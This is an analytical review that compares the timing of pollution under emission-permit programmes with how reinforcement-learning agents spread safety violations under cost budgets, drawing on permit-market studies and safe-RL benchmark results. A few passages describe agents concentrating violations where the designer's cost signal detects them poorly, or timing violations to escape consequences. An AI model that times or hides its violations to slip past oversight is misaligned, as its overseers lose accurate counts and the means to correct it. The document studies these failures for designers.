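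The regulator also has to issue the right number of permits. If firms receive them all at the start, 97.6 permits are enough for 50 tons in each period, because firms use 50 in the first period and the 47.6 they save grow to 50 by the second. If the regulator issued 100, firms would emit 51.2 tons in each period, or 102.4 in total.

An exchange rate equal to the interest rate is not always right. Kling and Rubin warn that their scheme depends on how far damage is linear and stationary, meaning that each ton does the same harm whenever firms emit it and however much else is in the air. More generally, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices that would produce the best emissions in each period, one banked permit should become

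$$x=(1+r)\,\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

permits in the second period. In the hot-summer example, with no interest and damage of $e^2/2$, the best emissions are 50 and 70 tons and the matching prices are 50 and 70. A banked permit should therefore cover only 0.71 tons. If heat also doubled the harm from every ton, the best level for the hot period would fall to 46.7 tons, and a banked permit should cover just 0.54.

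Setting these rates requires a lot of information. Leiby and Rubin (2000), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for the Control of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, extend the approach to pollutants that do harm both when firms emit them and as they accumulate. They acknowledge, in a passage that Hasegawa and Salant quote, that the regulator would have to know the marginal damage and how fast it changes. A regulator who knew that much might prefer to issue the right number of permits for each period and forbid banking and borrowing.

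A regulator that doesn't know firms' costs may have reason to give them some freedom over when they pollute. Hasegawa and Salant describe a two-period model by Andrew Yates and Mark Cronshaw in which, under certain conditions, banking and borrowing permits benefits society only if marginal damage rises less steeply with emissions than marginal abatement cost rises with cuts. Flexible timing is therefore worthwhile if bunching pollution adds little harm and spreading it out would be expensive for firms.

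### Compliance dates and expiry dates

Programmes differ in how long firms can wait before they hand over permits. Some require compliance every year and others every three years, so a firm may emit a ton long before it has to hand over a permit for it. Holland and Moore (2012), in *Market Design in Cap and Trade Programs*, prove that delaying compliance leaves emissions in every period unchanged if a market with immediate compliance meets two conditions.

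The first condition is that today's price equals the expected future price, discounted at the rate of interest:

$$p_t=\frac{\mathbb{E}_t[p_s]}{(1+r)^{s-t}}\qquad\text{for } s\ge t .$$

Traders enforce this by buying permits when they look cheap and selling them when they look expensive. The second condition is that, when several kinds of permit are valid for the same emissions, the kind a firm expects to be cheapest must remain cheapest however prices turn out. Holland and Moore could not construct a market in which this condition fails.

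Suppose a permit costs 50 dollars now, interest is 5%, and next year's price is equally likely to be 42 or 63. The expected price is 52.50, which is worth 50 today. A firm that must cover a ton of emissions now will cut that ton instead if it can do so for less than 50. A firm that can wait a year compares the cost of cutting with the same 50, so it makes the same choice. The delay makes the bill more uncertain, since the second firm will pay either 40 or 60 in today's money. Holland and Moore prove that, in general, delayed compliance leaves expected costs the same but increases the variance of costs.

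Unlike compliance dates, the dates between which a permit is valid can affect when firms pollute. In the hot-summer example, suppose firms receive all 100 permits at the start. They emit 30 tons in the first period and 70 in the second, whether they hand over permits after each period or only at the end. But if 50 of the permits were valid only in the first period and 50 only in the second, firms would emit 50 tons in each, again regardless of the compliance date. Holland and Moore found the same contrast in *When to Pollute, When to Abate?* (2012), which models the Los Angeles market for nitrogen oxides. That market has two overlapping sets of compliance dates and two sets of permits whose validity dates overlap, and only the overlap in permits affects the outcome, crucially so.

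If an agent's violation count resets at midnight, its unused budget effectively expires then. If an overseer merely reads the count at midnight and lets unused budget carry over, the theorem gives no reason for violations to cluster before the reading. Such clustering would suggest that some violations were not being counted, or that the agent expected to avoid the consequences.

One of the two exceptions Holland and Moore give is late allocation. Suppose uncontrolled emissions are 100 tons in each period, there is no interest, and the regulator issues 30 permits in the first period and 70 in the second, all valid for either. If firms must comply immediately, they can emit only 30 tons in the first period and 70 in the second. If they comply at the end, they can use the later permits for earlier emissions, so they emit 50 tons in each period.

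The other exception is a price ceiling that the regulator maintains by selling permits from a reserve. Suppose the ceiling is 50 dollars and all the permits come from a large reserve. A firm that must comply now pays 50 dollars a ton, so it emits 50 tons. A firm that can wait a year will also pay 50 dollars, but at 5% interest that is worth only 47.60 today, so it emits 52.4 tons.

These exceptions matter because regulators often add permits between compliance dates. *Cap-and-Trade Programs under Delayed Compliance* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2012) shows that when they do, and supply and demand are foreseeable, the permit price must rise at the rate of interest throughout the compliance period, even if firms cannot borrow permits from later periods. If the price rose more slowly, every firm would want to sell its permits early and buy them back just before they were due, so there would be no buyers.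 Holding back permits until late in the period therefore does not reduce emissions early in it. If firms had to cover emissions as they occurred, the same delay could raise the early price and reduce early emissions.

The same reasoning applies to a reserve that sells permits at a fixed price. No firm wants to buy from it early, because it could pay the same price later and earn interest in the meantime. But once traders expect the price on the compliance date to be high enough to make holding permits worthwhile, they buy the entire reserve at once. In a later version of the paper, Hasegawa and Salant (2014) warn that a reserve that seems large enough to hold the price down for a year may sell out in a day.

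A delayed bill can also encourage pollution if firms doubt that they will have to pay it. Hasegawa and Salant point out that over a long compliance period, a firm may go out of business before its permits are due, or a large utility may threaten to shut down if the regulator enforces the rules. Holland and Moore see a similar problem with unlimited borrowing. If firms borrow so many permits that the regulator would be forced to relax the cap, they have reason to borrow even more. In the extreme case, the permit price is zero and firms don't cut emissions until the regulator steps in.

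### What carries over to a trained agent

The permit price corresponds to the multiplier and the stock of permits to the budget, so the hot-summer result also applies to an agent. When the multiplier is the same in every period, the agent shifts its violations to the periods when it gains the most from them.

An agent's discounting of reward corresponds to a firm's interest rate. If a designer discounts reward by $\gamma_r$ per step but counts every violation equally, the agent's threshold at step $t$ is $\lambda/\gamma_r^t$, which is Hotelling's rule with an interest rate of $1/\gamma_r-1$. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, the threshold at step 100 is about 2.7 times its initial value, so the agent has a reason to use its budget early. Discounting cost at the same rate removes that reason, as Kling and Rubin's exchange rate does for firms. Under the rule that Ho and colleagues proposed, unused budget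 grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step, which is equivalent to paying interest on banked permits. Unlike a firm's interest rate, which comes from financial markets, the agent's discount factor is the designer's choice.

Firms can also trade permits, whereas an agent working alone can only change the timing of its own violations. Holding permits is risky because governments can change the rules. In the two-period example without interest, a 10% chance that banked permits will become worthless raises first-period emissions from 50 to 52.6 tons. An agent with a separate cap for each episode has a similar reason to violate early if the episode may end before it has used its budget.

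Firms and agents also differ in foresight. In Schennach's model, firms know in advance how many permits they will receive, and an expected rise in demand raises the price before it happens. An agent's multiplier comes from past training. If an agent trained on many pairs of cool and hot periods like those in the example, it could settle on a multiplier of 70 and commit 30 violations and then 70, without forecasting anything. But suppose the hot period became hotter after training, with 180 uncontrolled violations instead of 140. Firms that saw this coming would bid the price up to 90 and emit 10 tons and then 90, still within their 100 permits. An agent that kept its multiplier of 70 would commit 30 violations and then 110, exceeding the budget by 40.

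Permit programs also depend on accurate meters. Plants in the Acid Rain Program must run monitors that record their emissions hourly, and Holland and Moore cite compliance rates above 99%. An agent's violation uses up budget only if the designer's cost signal detects it, so training can favor times and places where detection is weak. The invariance theorem doesn't apply to undetected violations, because it assumes that a firm needs a permit for every ton.

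Finally, pollution covered by a permit is lawful, and a regulator sets a cap expecting firms to use their permits. Economists count it as a benefit when firms time their emissions to save money. But a violation within budget is still an act that the designer wanted to prevent, and the designer usually doesn't want the agent to use its whole budget. The proofs that free timing minimises firms' costs therefore give the designer little reason to let the agent choose when to commit violations, and Kling and Rubin's objection applies whenever ten violations close together do more harm than ten spread out.

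## Did emission caps concentrate pollution in time?

Power plants under emission caps polluted most on hot days, mainly because people used more electricity then. Researchers have found little evidence that permit trading made those peaks higher. Cheap permits seem to have had a larger effect, because they gave power companies a reason to run their pollution controls less or delay buying them. Compliance dates strongly affected when European firms bought permits, but those permits covered pollution from the year before.

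### Hourly emissions in the north-eastern United States

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) from power plants help to form smog. In 1999 a group of north-eastern states began to cap NOx emissions from May to September under the NOx Budget programme. A permit covered one ton emitted at any time in those five months. But smog reached unhealthy levels on fewer than 20 days in a typical year, in episodes of two to five days. These were usually hot days, when air conditioning also raised the demand for electricity. Firms could therefore meet the seasonal cap and still emit the most NOx on the days when it did the most harm.

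Farrell (2003), in *Temporal Hotspots in Emission Trading Programs*, tested whether emissions trading concentrated pollution in time. Some plants spray ammonia or urea into the exhaust, which turns NOx into nitrogen and water. Operators can adjust this equipment almost immediately, so they could time their emissions. Turning it down when electricity is expensive could let a plant sell more power. Farrell obtained hourly emissions data for 1998 to 2001 and interviewed regulators, brokers and managers at regulated firms. The study focused on 137 large plants, which produced 81% of the regulated emissions in 2000.

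| May to September | Total NOx (tons) | Average hour (pounds) | Highest hour (pounds) | Highest hour divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, before the cap | 156,484 | 83,310 | 134,947 | 1.6 |
| 1999 | 120,048 | 63,082 | 115,628 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 117,025 | 60,640 | 124,125 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 111,043 | 57,223 | 126,556 | 2.2 |

Total emissions fell by 29% between 1998 and 2001, but emissions in the highest hour fell by only 6%. Emissions therefore became more concentrated in time, although no hour under the cap had emissions as high as the worst hour before it. During the year's worst smog episode, hourly emissions averaged 8% above the rate for the whole season in 2000 and about 75% above it in 2001.

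Demand explains much of the 2001 figure. Power output during that episode peaked at 52 gigawatts, compared with 37 to 39 in the other three. Yet its smog was the mildest of the four, so the plants' emissions alone did not determine how bad the air became.

Farrell compared the worst smog episode of 2000 with other three-day periods of similar power output to separate the effect of demand from that of operators' choices. Dividing total emissions by total output gives 1.16 tons per gigawatt-hour during the episode, 1.17 during an ordinary period that summer, and 1.56 outside the capped season. Plants therefore emitted less per unit of electricity while the cap applied, and no more during the episode than at other times that summer.

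Farrell then fitted regressions to all 8,760 hours of 2000. For the whole region, one of them was

$$E_h=6{,}400+3.37\,G_h-16{,}600\,S_h,$$

where $E_h$ is the NOx emitted in hour $h$, in pounds, $G_h$ is the electricity generated, in megawatt-hours, and $S_h$ is 1 during the capped season and 0 otherwise. At any given output, plants emitted 16,600 pounds less per hour during the season. Generation alone explained 78% of the variation in hourly emissions, and adding the season raised this to 94%.

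If operators turned controls down to profit from expensive electricity, electricity prices should help predict emissions. Farrell had a full year of prices only for the PJM grid, which held just over half of the region's generating capacity. Adding these prices left the share of variation in emissions explained at 84%. Emissions were higher when prices were higher, as the hypothesis predicts, by about 1,560 pounds of NOx per hour for each $100. But that is only about a tenth of the season's effect on the same grid, and it could also result from dirtier plants starting up when demand was high.

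The last test estimated how much NOx each extra megawatt-hour added within three-day periods. The figure was 2.27 pounds during the worst episode of 2000, 3.01 during the similar summer period and 4.02 outside the season. If operators had relaxed their controls as demand rose during the episode, its figure would have been higher than the other two. Farrell could not explain why the episode's figure was so low, and each estimate uses only 72 hours of data.

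The interviews suggest why operators didn't try to time their emissions. In summer 2000, permits cost about $0.40 per megawatt-hour of electricity, which sold for $42 on average and more than $1,500 at its peak. Contracts penalised plants that generated more or less than they had promised, so reliability mattered more than small savings on pollution control. Most firms saw the programme as a rule to comply with rather than a market to profit from, and many traded only when they revised their compliance plans, perhaps once or twice a year.

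Farrell concluded that demand caused the peaks, and that they would probably have occurred under conventional limits on emission rates too. But the market was small and thinly traded, permits were cheap, and the data covered only the programme's early years. Firms might behave differently under a tighter cap. They also had little equipment to turn down. Even in 2002, at most 28 of the region's 415 large generating units had controls that spray ammonia or urea.

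### Peaks under the later caps

A broader programme with a similar seasonal cap replaced the original one in 2003. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NOx Budget Trading Program* (2004) found that seasonal emissions in the participating north-eastern states fell by more than 30% from 2002 to 2003, although plants burned more fuel. Average daily emissions and emissions on the worst day both fell significantly. The agency took this as evidence that a seasonal cap can lower daily peaks. It relied on Farrell's study for its account of how operators behaved during smog episodes, so its report does not independently confirm that account. Emissions can also become more concentrated in time while peaks fall, as they did between 1998 and 2001.

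Two years later, a heat wave produced a much larger surge. McNevin's *Surge in NOx Emissions on High Ozone, High Electric Demand Days* (2008) compares July 26, 2005, then the record day for electricity demand, with an average day that June. In six states from Maryland to Connecticut, emissions from what McNevin calls peaking units rose from 492 to 1,202 tons, and emissions per megawatt-hour rose from 1.50 to 2.11 pounds.

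These figures imply that the units generated about 74% more electricity. At the June emission rate, that increase alone would have raised emissions to about 855 tons. The other 347 tons came from dirtier generation. Coal plants with poor controls ran harder, old oil-fired boilers started up, and quick-starting turbines with high emissions met the hourly peaks. Many of the dirtiest units dated from the 1970s or earlier.

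Demand triggered this surge, and McNevin does not attribute it to trading. But a seasonal cap can leave such units dirty, because firms save money by cutting emissions where each ton is cheapest to remove. Suppose equipment that removes 80% of a unit's NOx costs $1 million a season. On a coal unit that would emit 1,000 tons, it removes 800 tons at $1,250 per ton. On a turbine that runs only on the hottest days and would emit 30 tons, it removes 24 tons at about $42,000 per ton.

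A firm would install the equipment on the coal unit and buy permits for the turbine. This would lower average emissions more than peak emissions. Neither Farrell nor McNevin tested this explanation, but it would fit the pattern from 1998 to 2001. If it is correct, the cap rewarded firms for equipment choices that concentrated pollution in time, without any operator changing a setting on a hot day.

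Adler and Severnini (2020), in *Timing Matters*, looked for shifts within the day using hourly measurements of ozone, the main harmful gas in smog, from 1980 to 2008. They compared how ozone changed from April, just before the capped season, to May in states that joined the 2003 programme and states that did not, adjusting for temperature. The programme slightly reduced ozone in the morning, made no economically significant difference during the afternoon peak, and was associated with a small increase in the evening. Comparing September with October gave similar results.

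Firms therefore don't appear to have moved emissions into or out of the most harmful hours. The permit rules gave them no reason to. The evidence is indirect, because weather and other pollutants also affect ozone, and it covers timing within the day, not between hot and cool days.

### When permits cost less than running the controls

A 2016 study by McNevin found that the number of coal-fired units with catalytic controls, the most effective kind, rose from six in 1998 to 250 in 2014 across the states in a later federal programme. But plants were using the equipment less. Average seasonal emission rates rose substantially under the Clean Air Interstate Rule, a successor to the NOx Budget, as permit prices fell below the cost of the chemicals needed to run the controls.

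If it takes $500 of chemicals to remove a ton of NOx, an operator saves money by running the controls when a permit costs $2,000 and by leaving them off when it costs $100. The same plant can therefore emit much more NOx in one year than in the next, even though its controls stay installed.

McNevin estimated that plants released more than 290,000 tons of avoidable NOx over five summers. Cheap permits probably contributed, but coal plants also faced stronger competition for less business, as the price of natural gas fell by 77% between June 2008 and April 2012 and electricity generation declined. The rise appears in seasonal averages, which cannot show whether operators chose hot days to turn the controls down.

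A violation budget can fail in the same way. If the budget is so loose that the multiplier falls close to zero, a trained agent has little reason to take a safe action that lowers its reward, even if it has learned how. Violations would then increase in periods when the budget is loose, without any attempt by the agent to avoid detection.

### Los Angeles before and during the 2000 crisis

RECLAIM, the NOx market in greater Los Angeles, began in 1994 with a generous cap that was due to shrink until 2003. EPA's 2002 evaluation describes what followed, based largely on interviews with more than 20 people at companies, brokers, regulators and environmental groups. The local regulator disagreed with many of the interviewees' views.

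Firms had surplus permits for 14,813 tons in 1994 and 10,267 tons in 1995. In 1996, permits for the current year sold for only $154 a ton. Many power producers cancelled their orders for catalytic controls and relied on permits instead. New controls took 18 to 36 months to install, so these firms could not respond quickly once the surplus was gone.

The surplus of permits ran out just as demand for electricity surged. In the summer of 2000, drought in the Northwest reduced the supply of hydropower, and power companies in the Los Angeles area restarted old, inefficient boilers. According to EPA, emissions from generating plants rose greatly. *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices* (Kolstad and Wolak, 2003) reports that permits for 2000 sold for an average of $2.25 a pound in 1999 and $21.11 in 2000, or roughly $4,500 and $42,000 a ton. In 2001 the average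 was $23.19 a pound. EPA (2015) adds that some facilities struggled to keep their emissions to the required levels.

In 2001 the regulator separated power producers from the rest of the market and required them to submit schedules for installing controls. It also let them comply by paying a fee. Many companies had begun to install controls when permit prices jumped in summer 2000, but more than a year passed before this reduced demand for permits and brought the price down.

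California's electricity market paid every generator the price of the most expensive accepted bid, so generators could pass the cost of permits on to electricity buyers. This weakened the incentive to cut emissions that a ninefold rise in permit prices would normally create. Kolstad and Wolak argue that some generators benefited from expensive permits, which helped to justify higher bids. Companies with plants both inside and outside the Los Angeles area paid more than other permit buyers for 2000 and 2001 permits, though not for earlier ones. Generating units in the area also ran much more than a competitive-market model predicted they would if their owners treated permits as a real cost.

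High demand therefore started the 2000 peak, and years of cheap permits made it worse by delaying pollution controls. Once the crisis began, the permit price did little to restrain firms that could pass it on. None of these causes depends on a compliance date.

RECLAIM's accounting rules could still have affected timing in other years. Permits were valid for 12 months. Half the firms received permits that ran from January to December and the other half received ones that ran from July to June, but any firm could use either kind. A firm that was short of permits in September 2000 could buy some valid until June 2001, then cover its emissions in early 2001 with permits that had started in January. By repeating such exchanges, firms could move permits through time even though the rules banned ordinary banking.

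*When to Pollute, When to Abate?* tests whether emission caps concentrated pollution in time, using records from 1994 to 2006. Firms used a considerable share of permits from the opposite cycle, which shows that they exploited the overlap between cycles. The study's model also predicts that firms would delay cuts in emissions, but the published version reports only weak and inconclusive support for the model's predictions. The records therefore don't establish that using permits from the opposite cycle changed when firms polluted.

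RECLAIM assigned firms to the two cycles at random, which allowed a more direct test. Firms on the July cycle received about 15% more permits for the first half of each calendar year than firms on the January cycle. J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports no detectable difference in emissions between the groups. This result does not support the idea that firms polluted more when they had just received more permits, though it does not rule out an effect.

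### Early cuts under the Acid Rain Program

Because RECLAIM permits expired, the surplus of about 25,000 tons from 1994 and 1995 was worthless by 2000. Firms had little reason to cut emissions early, since they could not save the permits for later. The Acid Rain Program did let firms save permits, and during its first phase they emitted less than their permits allowed and saved the rest for the stricter second phase.

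Suppose a firm receives 100 permits a year for five years and then 60 a year for the next five. Without banking, it might emit 100 tons a year and then 60. With banking, it could emit 85 tons a year in the first period, save 75 permits in total, and emit 75 tons a year in the second. Total emissions are 800 tons either way, but banking reduces the drop between periods from 40 tons a year to 10. An overseer who looked only at the second period would see the firm emit 15 tons a year more than its new permits covered, and might miss the earlier cuts that offset the excess.

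Ellerman and Montero (2007) judged the banking of permits in the Acid Rain Program reasonably efficient, although many observers had thought firms were saving too many. They compared the national pattern of cuts with the one that would have minimised firms' costs. Banking let firms prepare for a tighter cap that they knew was coming, so they made cuts earlier and their emissions were spread more evenly than the yearly permit allocations. Being allowed to bank could have made the peak in Los Angeles worse, because firms there could have used their 25,000 tons of surplus permits during the 2000 power shortage.

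### Late purchases in the European carbon market

The clearest clustering around a compliance date is in permit purchases, rather than emissions, in the European Union's carbon market. In *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets*, Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied about 2.8 million registry records from 2005 to September 2022, when firms had to hand over permits by the end of each April. Firms' net purchases in April averaged about 197 million permits, roughly 18 times as many as in a typical other month.

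Those permits covered emissions from the previous calendar year, so a factory that burned coal in June 2018 might not buy the permits for it until April 2019. A researcher who used purchases to measure pollution would therefore see a large April peak even if every factory had emitted at a constant rate.

Borri and colleagues attribute the April rush to the effort and expense of taking part in the market. Buying early takes staff time, internal approval and a trading relationship. About 37% of firms make no trades in a given year, and some firms that need permits wait until the deadline forces them to buy. Banks and other intermediaries can supply only so many permits at once without charging more, so the price tends to rise. Between 2009 and 2022, the average return on permits in April was 8.6%.

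A predictable rise of that size conflicts with one of the conditions in Holland and Moore's theorem on compliance dates, that today's price equals the expected future price after allowing for interest. If permits cost €50 in March and firms expect about €54.50 in April, a firm that plans to buy in April should base its decisions on the higher price. Waiting to buy could therefore give the firm a reason to cut emissions throughout the year that the permits cover, but no reason to pollute more as the deadline approaches.

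Borri and colleagues fitted a model to the market and estimate that dividing firms into four groups with different deadlines would reduce the April price premium by 58%. The cap and total emissions would stay the same. Their study cannot show whether factories polluted more in some months than in others, because firms in the European market report verified emissions only once a year.

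## Do reinforcement-learning agents concentrate their violations?

Trained agents often commit a large share of their violations in a small share of episodes, and some violate for long unbroken stretches. The experiments so far suggest several causes that involve no strategy, including hard tasks and too little training. None of these experiments tests whether agents move their violations when the counting rules change.

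### A few episodes with much of the cost

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms in simulated arenas where a small robot drives to goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each add an adjustable multiplier to a common training method. FOCOPS and CPO make small changes to the policy that should keep its expected cost within the budget. After a million steps of training, each policy ran for 100 episodes, each with a budget of 25 and a new arrangement of hazards.

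The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it. It would be 10% in every row if every episode had the same cost.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Worst tenth's share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
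| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

Violations in the worst tenth of episodes reached 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Chance explains only part of this. SAC-Lagrangian averaged 48 violations per episode on PointGoal1. If every step carried the same independent risk of a violation, it would have averaged about 60 in its worst tenth of episodes, but it averaged 116. The same calculation gives about 27 for CPO, which averaged 139 in its worst tenth.

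However, eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average, so an overseer who looked only at mean cost would have caught them. CPO is the exception, with a mean of 19, but its return was only 2.9, while three other algorithms reached about 25. Its compliance may not be reliable either. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) trained CPO on the same task for ten times as many steps and measured a mean cost of 42.6, all of it from the worse half of the episodes.

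Tetteh and Fleming found two more policies with a low mean cost but a very high cost in their worst episodes. Both were on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a block to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 76. OQ-SAC, which penalises actions with a high predicted tail cost, had a mean of 20 and averaged 204 in its worst tenth. Nearly all the cost therefore fell in the worst tenth of episodes. But both agents earned a return of about zero, so the clearest cases of policies with an acceptable average but terrible episodes come from agents that had barely learned the task.

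### Tighter limits in arenas and on the running track

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter training methods on PointGoal1, and two of them on PointButton1 as well. One estimated where the robot could still avoid violations and trained it to pursue reward only there. Another showed the agent its remaining budget and replaced its reward with a penalty once the budget was gone. A third adjusted the multiplier using the recent episodes with the most violations instead of the average. The last predicted a range of future violation totals for each action and penalised the high end of that range.

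None of these brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. The archive contains 38 training runs, but only one per configuration, so luck could have affected any single result.

The agents that could see their remaining budget are the most relevant to strategic timing, but only four runs used them. Tetteh and Fleming report total costs and returns for those runs, not the steps at which violations occurred, so we can't tell whether the agents saved their budget for later or used it early.

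Stricter training worked much better in the locomotion tasks, where a robot runs under a speed limit. On one of them, HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 and a worst-tenth cost of 597. In 200 episodes from one of its policies, costs formed low and high clusters, with 85 episodes above 250. But when Tetteh and Fleming trained one policy with a target of 10 instead of 25, its worst-tenth cost fell to zero and it still earned a return of 1,693. OQ-SAC also reached zero, with a return of 2,868. It kept the worst tenth within budget on every run in three of the four locomotion tasks and on four of five runs in the other, but did not do so in any of four navigation tasks.

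Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its worst episodes when safe episodes are common and also earn a high return. A running robot can go slightly slower in every episode, whereas a robot in a crowded arena may have to cross hazards to reach its goal. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within budget. But the worst episodes were controllable in every running task and no navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

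### Killing cows in Craftax

Agents in a survival game called Craftax concentrated their violations much less. Singh and colleagues made it a violation to kill passive creatures such as cows, which are an easy source of food. An agent trained without this rule killed at least one passive creature in 95% of episodes.

The comparison covered four training methods. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, and in some versions a violation also ends the episode. The second maximises a weighted sum of reward and violations. The third is a Lagrangian method with a budget on average violations. The fourth uses a per-episode objective, which gives almost no credit for an episode's reward once that episode exceeds its own budget. On a plot of mean return against mean violations, all four methods lay on the same curve.

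Singh and colleagues then compared three of the agents at similar returns, using about 2,400 episodes for each.

| Training objective | Return | Episodes with more than one killing | Mean killings in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode objective gave the lightest tail without reducing return, although its advantage over the Lagrangian was small. The weighted-sum agent's tail was about twice as heavy, but its violation rate was also about twice as high. Singh and colleagues matched the agents by return, so the weighted-sum agent's worst episodes partly reflect that it killed more overall.

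Neither the Lagrangian nor the weighted-sum agent bunched its killings into fewer episodes than chance would. The Lagrangian agent killed in 48% of episodes and averaged about 0.5 killings per episode. If those killings had happened independently at random moments, about 9% of episodes would have had two or more, but only 1.3% did. For the weighted-sum agent, the same calculation gives about 23%, compared with 13.8% in the experiment. Singh and colleagues found that most of the temptation came from the first killing in an episode, so a second gained the agent little, and these diminishing returns spread the violations out, as the theory predicts.

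The per-episode agents also left much of a larger budget unused. When Singh and colleagues allowed two or four killings per episode, the worst tenth averaged 1.50 and 2.10 killings, respectively, and return did not improve. Their objective slightly penalized every killing, even within the budget, which discouraged killings with little benefit.

The per-episode agent could see its running totals of reward and violations, which could have explained its lighter tail. To test this, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to a weighted-sum agent. Its worst tenth averaged 1.12 killings at a return of 32.5, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted-sum agent at 32.9. The extra information made little difference without the per-episode objective. The control did not match the per-episode agent's 1.04, although its return was lower than those of the agents in the table, which should have made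 this easier because lower returns generally go with fewer killings.

The difference was larger in a second test, where the agent was allowed to harvest eight units of wood per episode and each further unit was a violation. At a return of about 34.5, the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations under the per-episode objective and 3.73 under the Lagrangian. However, one training run collapsed. The penalty for each violation was also almost as large as its benefit, so the agent had little reason to use its budget. In both tests, Singh and colleagues counted violations per episode but did not report when they occurred within an episode.

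### Long runs within an episode

Tetteh and Fleming examined how violations accumulated within episodes, using 40 test episodes from one OQ-SAC policy per task. In the navigation episodes with the highest costs, violations accumulated over long stretches rather than in a single burst. The running robots' costs stayed near zero. These results can't show whether an agent would hurry to use up a budget before it expires, because OQ-SAC trains with a fixed penalty per unit of cost and does not show the agent how much budget remains.

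Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure of such stretches in 2024. They illustrate it with two paths around the edge of a forbidden circle. Both have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of violations is eight steps on one path and three on the other. To compare training methods, they divide the longest run in each episode by the episode's length and take the largest result from each batch of episodes:

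$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{MCC}_D\right].$$

Here EMCC stands for expected maximum consecutive cost steps, $D$ is the batch, $m_\tau$ is the number of steps in the longest run of cost steps in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. In a 50-step episode, a longest run of eight steps would give 0.16, and a longest run of three would give 0.06. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, and average only the highest tenth of batches to focus on the longest runs.

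EMCC can rank agents differently from total cost. In one task, a robot earned reward for moving in a circle and incurred cost for leaving a marked area. SAC-Lagrangian violated the constraint on 33% of its training steps, and WCSAC, which limits tail cost to control bad episodes, did so on 18%. Yet in the last third of training, WCSAC had much longer runs of violations, with an EMCC of 0.64 compared with 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian.

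Comparisons between other algorithms need more care. On that task, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 20 episodes per batch, while SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC collected one. The largest value among 20 episodes will usually exceed the value from a single episode, even if the agents behave alike. The measure also includes the experiments and mistakes agents make while still learning.

Newer benchmarks measure how long violations last in trained robot policies. *SafeManip* (2026) counts the violating steps in each episode, because the share of episodes with any violation doesn't distinguish brief violations from long ones. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures the longest unbroken violation of each safety rule by robots that handle household objects. In episodes where a robot used too much force, the longest violation lasted a median of one step in one set of tasks and four in another. When a robot knocked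 a nearby object out of place, the median was 42 to 47 steps.

A single clumsy movement can cause one of these long runs, because an object that a robot has pushed aside usually stays there and can count as a violation at every later step. Also, most of the policies in *SafeVLA-Bench* learned from demonstrations, without a violation budget. A long run of violations is therefore weak evidence that a budget influenced an agent's timing.

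### Explanations that need no strategy

Some episodes were harder than others because Tetteh and Fleming rearranged the hazards each time. A robot could start with an easy route in one episode and a blocked route in the next. They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 while keeping the training settings fixed. The worst-tenth cost was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. With two hazards it was 116, even though the agent earned no reward and stayed within budget in 94% of episodes. Each setting had only one training run, so the two-hazard result could be due to chance.

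Their test procedure allows a stronger check, which they do not report. Every policy for a given task was tested on the same 100 numbered layouts. If the same layouts were among those with the most violations for every algorithm, the layouts would be the likely cause, whereas the policies would be the more likely cause if each algorithm failed on different ones.

Some tasks may be impossible to complete without a violation. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, every successful attempt by every policy to move an object from a drawer to a counter broke a safety rule. On 26 of the 58 tasks that at least three policies could complete, even the safest policy broke a rule in some of its successful attempts. An agent that faces such tasks in a few of its episodes would have a heavy-tailed distribution of violations, however safely it acted in the rest.

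The reward can also keep an agent in violation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that earned reward for circling a point at a set distance, which took it outside the permitted area. An agent trained without any penalty for violations circled outside for a whole episode. It had no budget, so it could not have been timing its violations around one.

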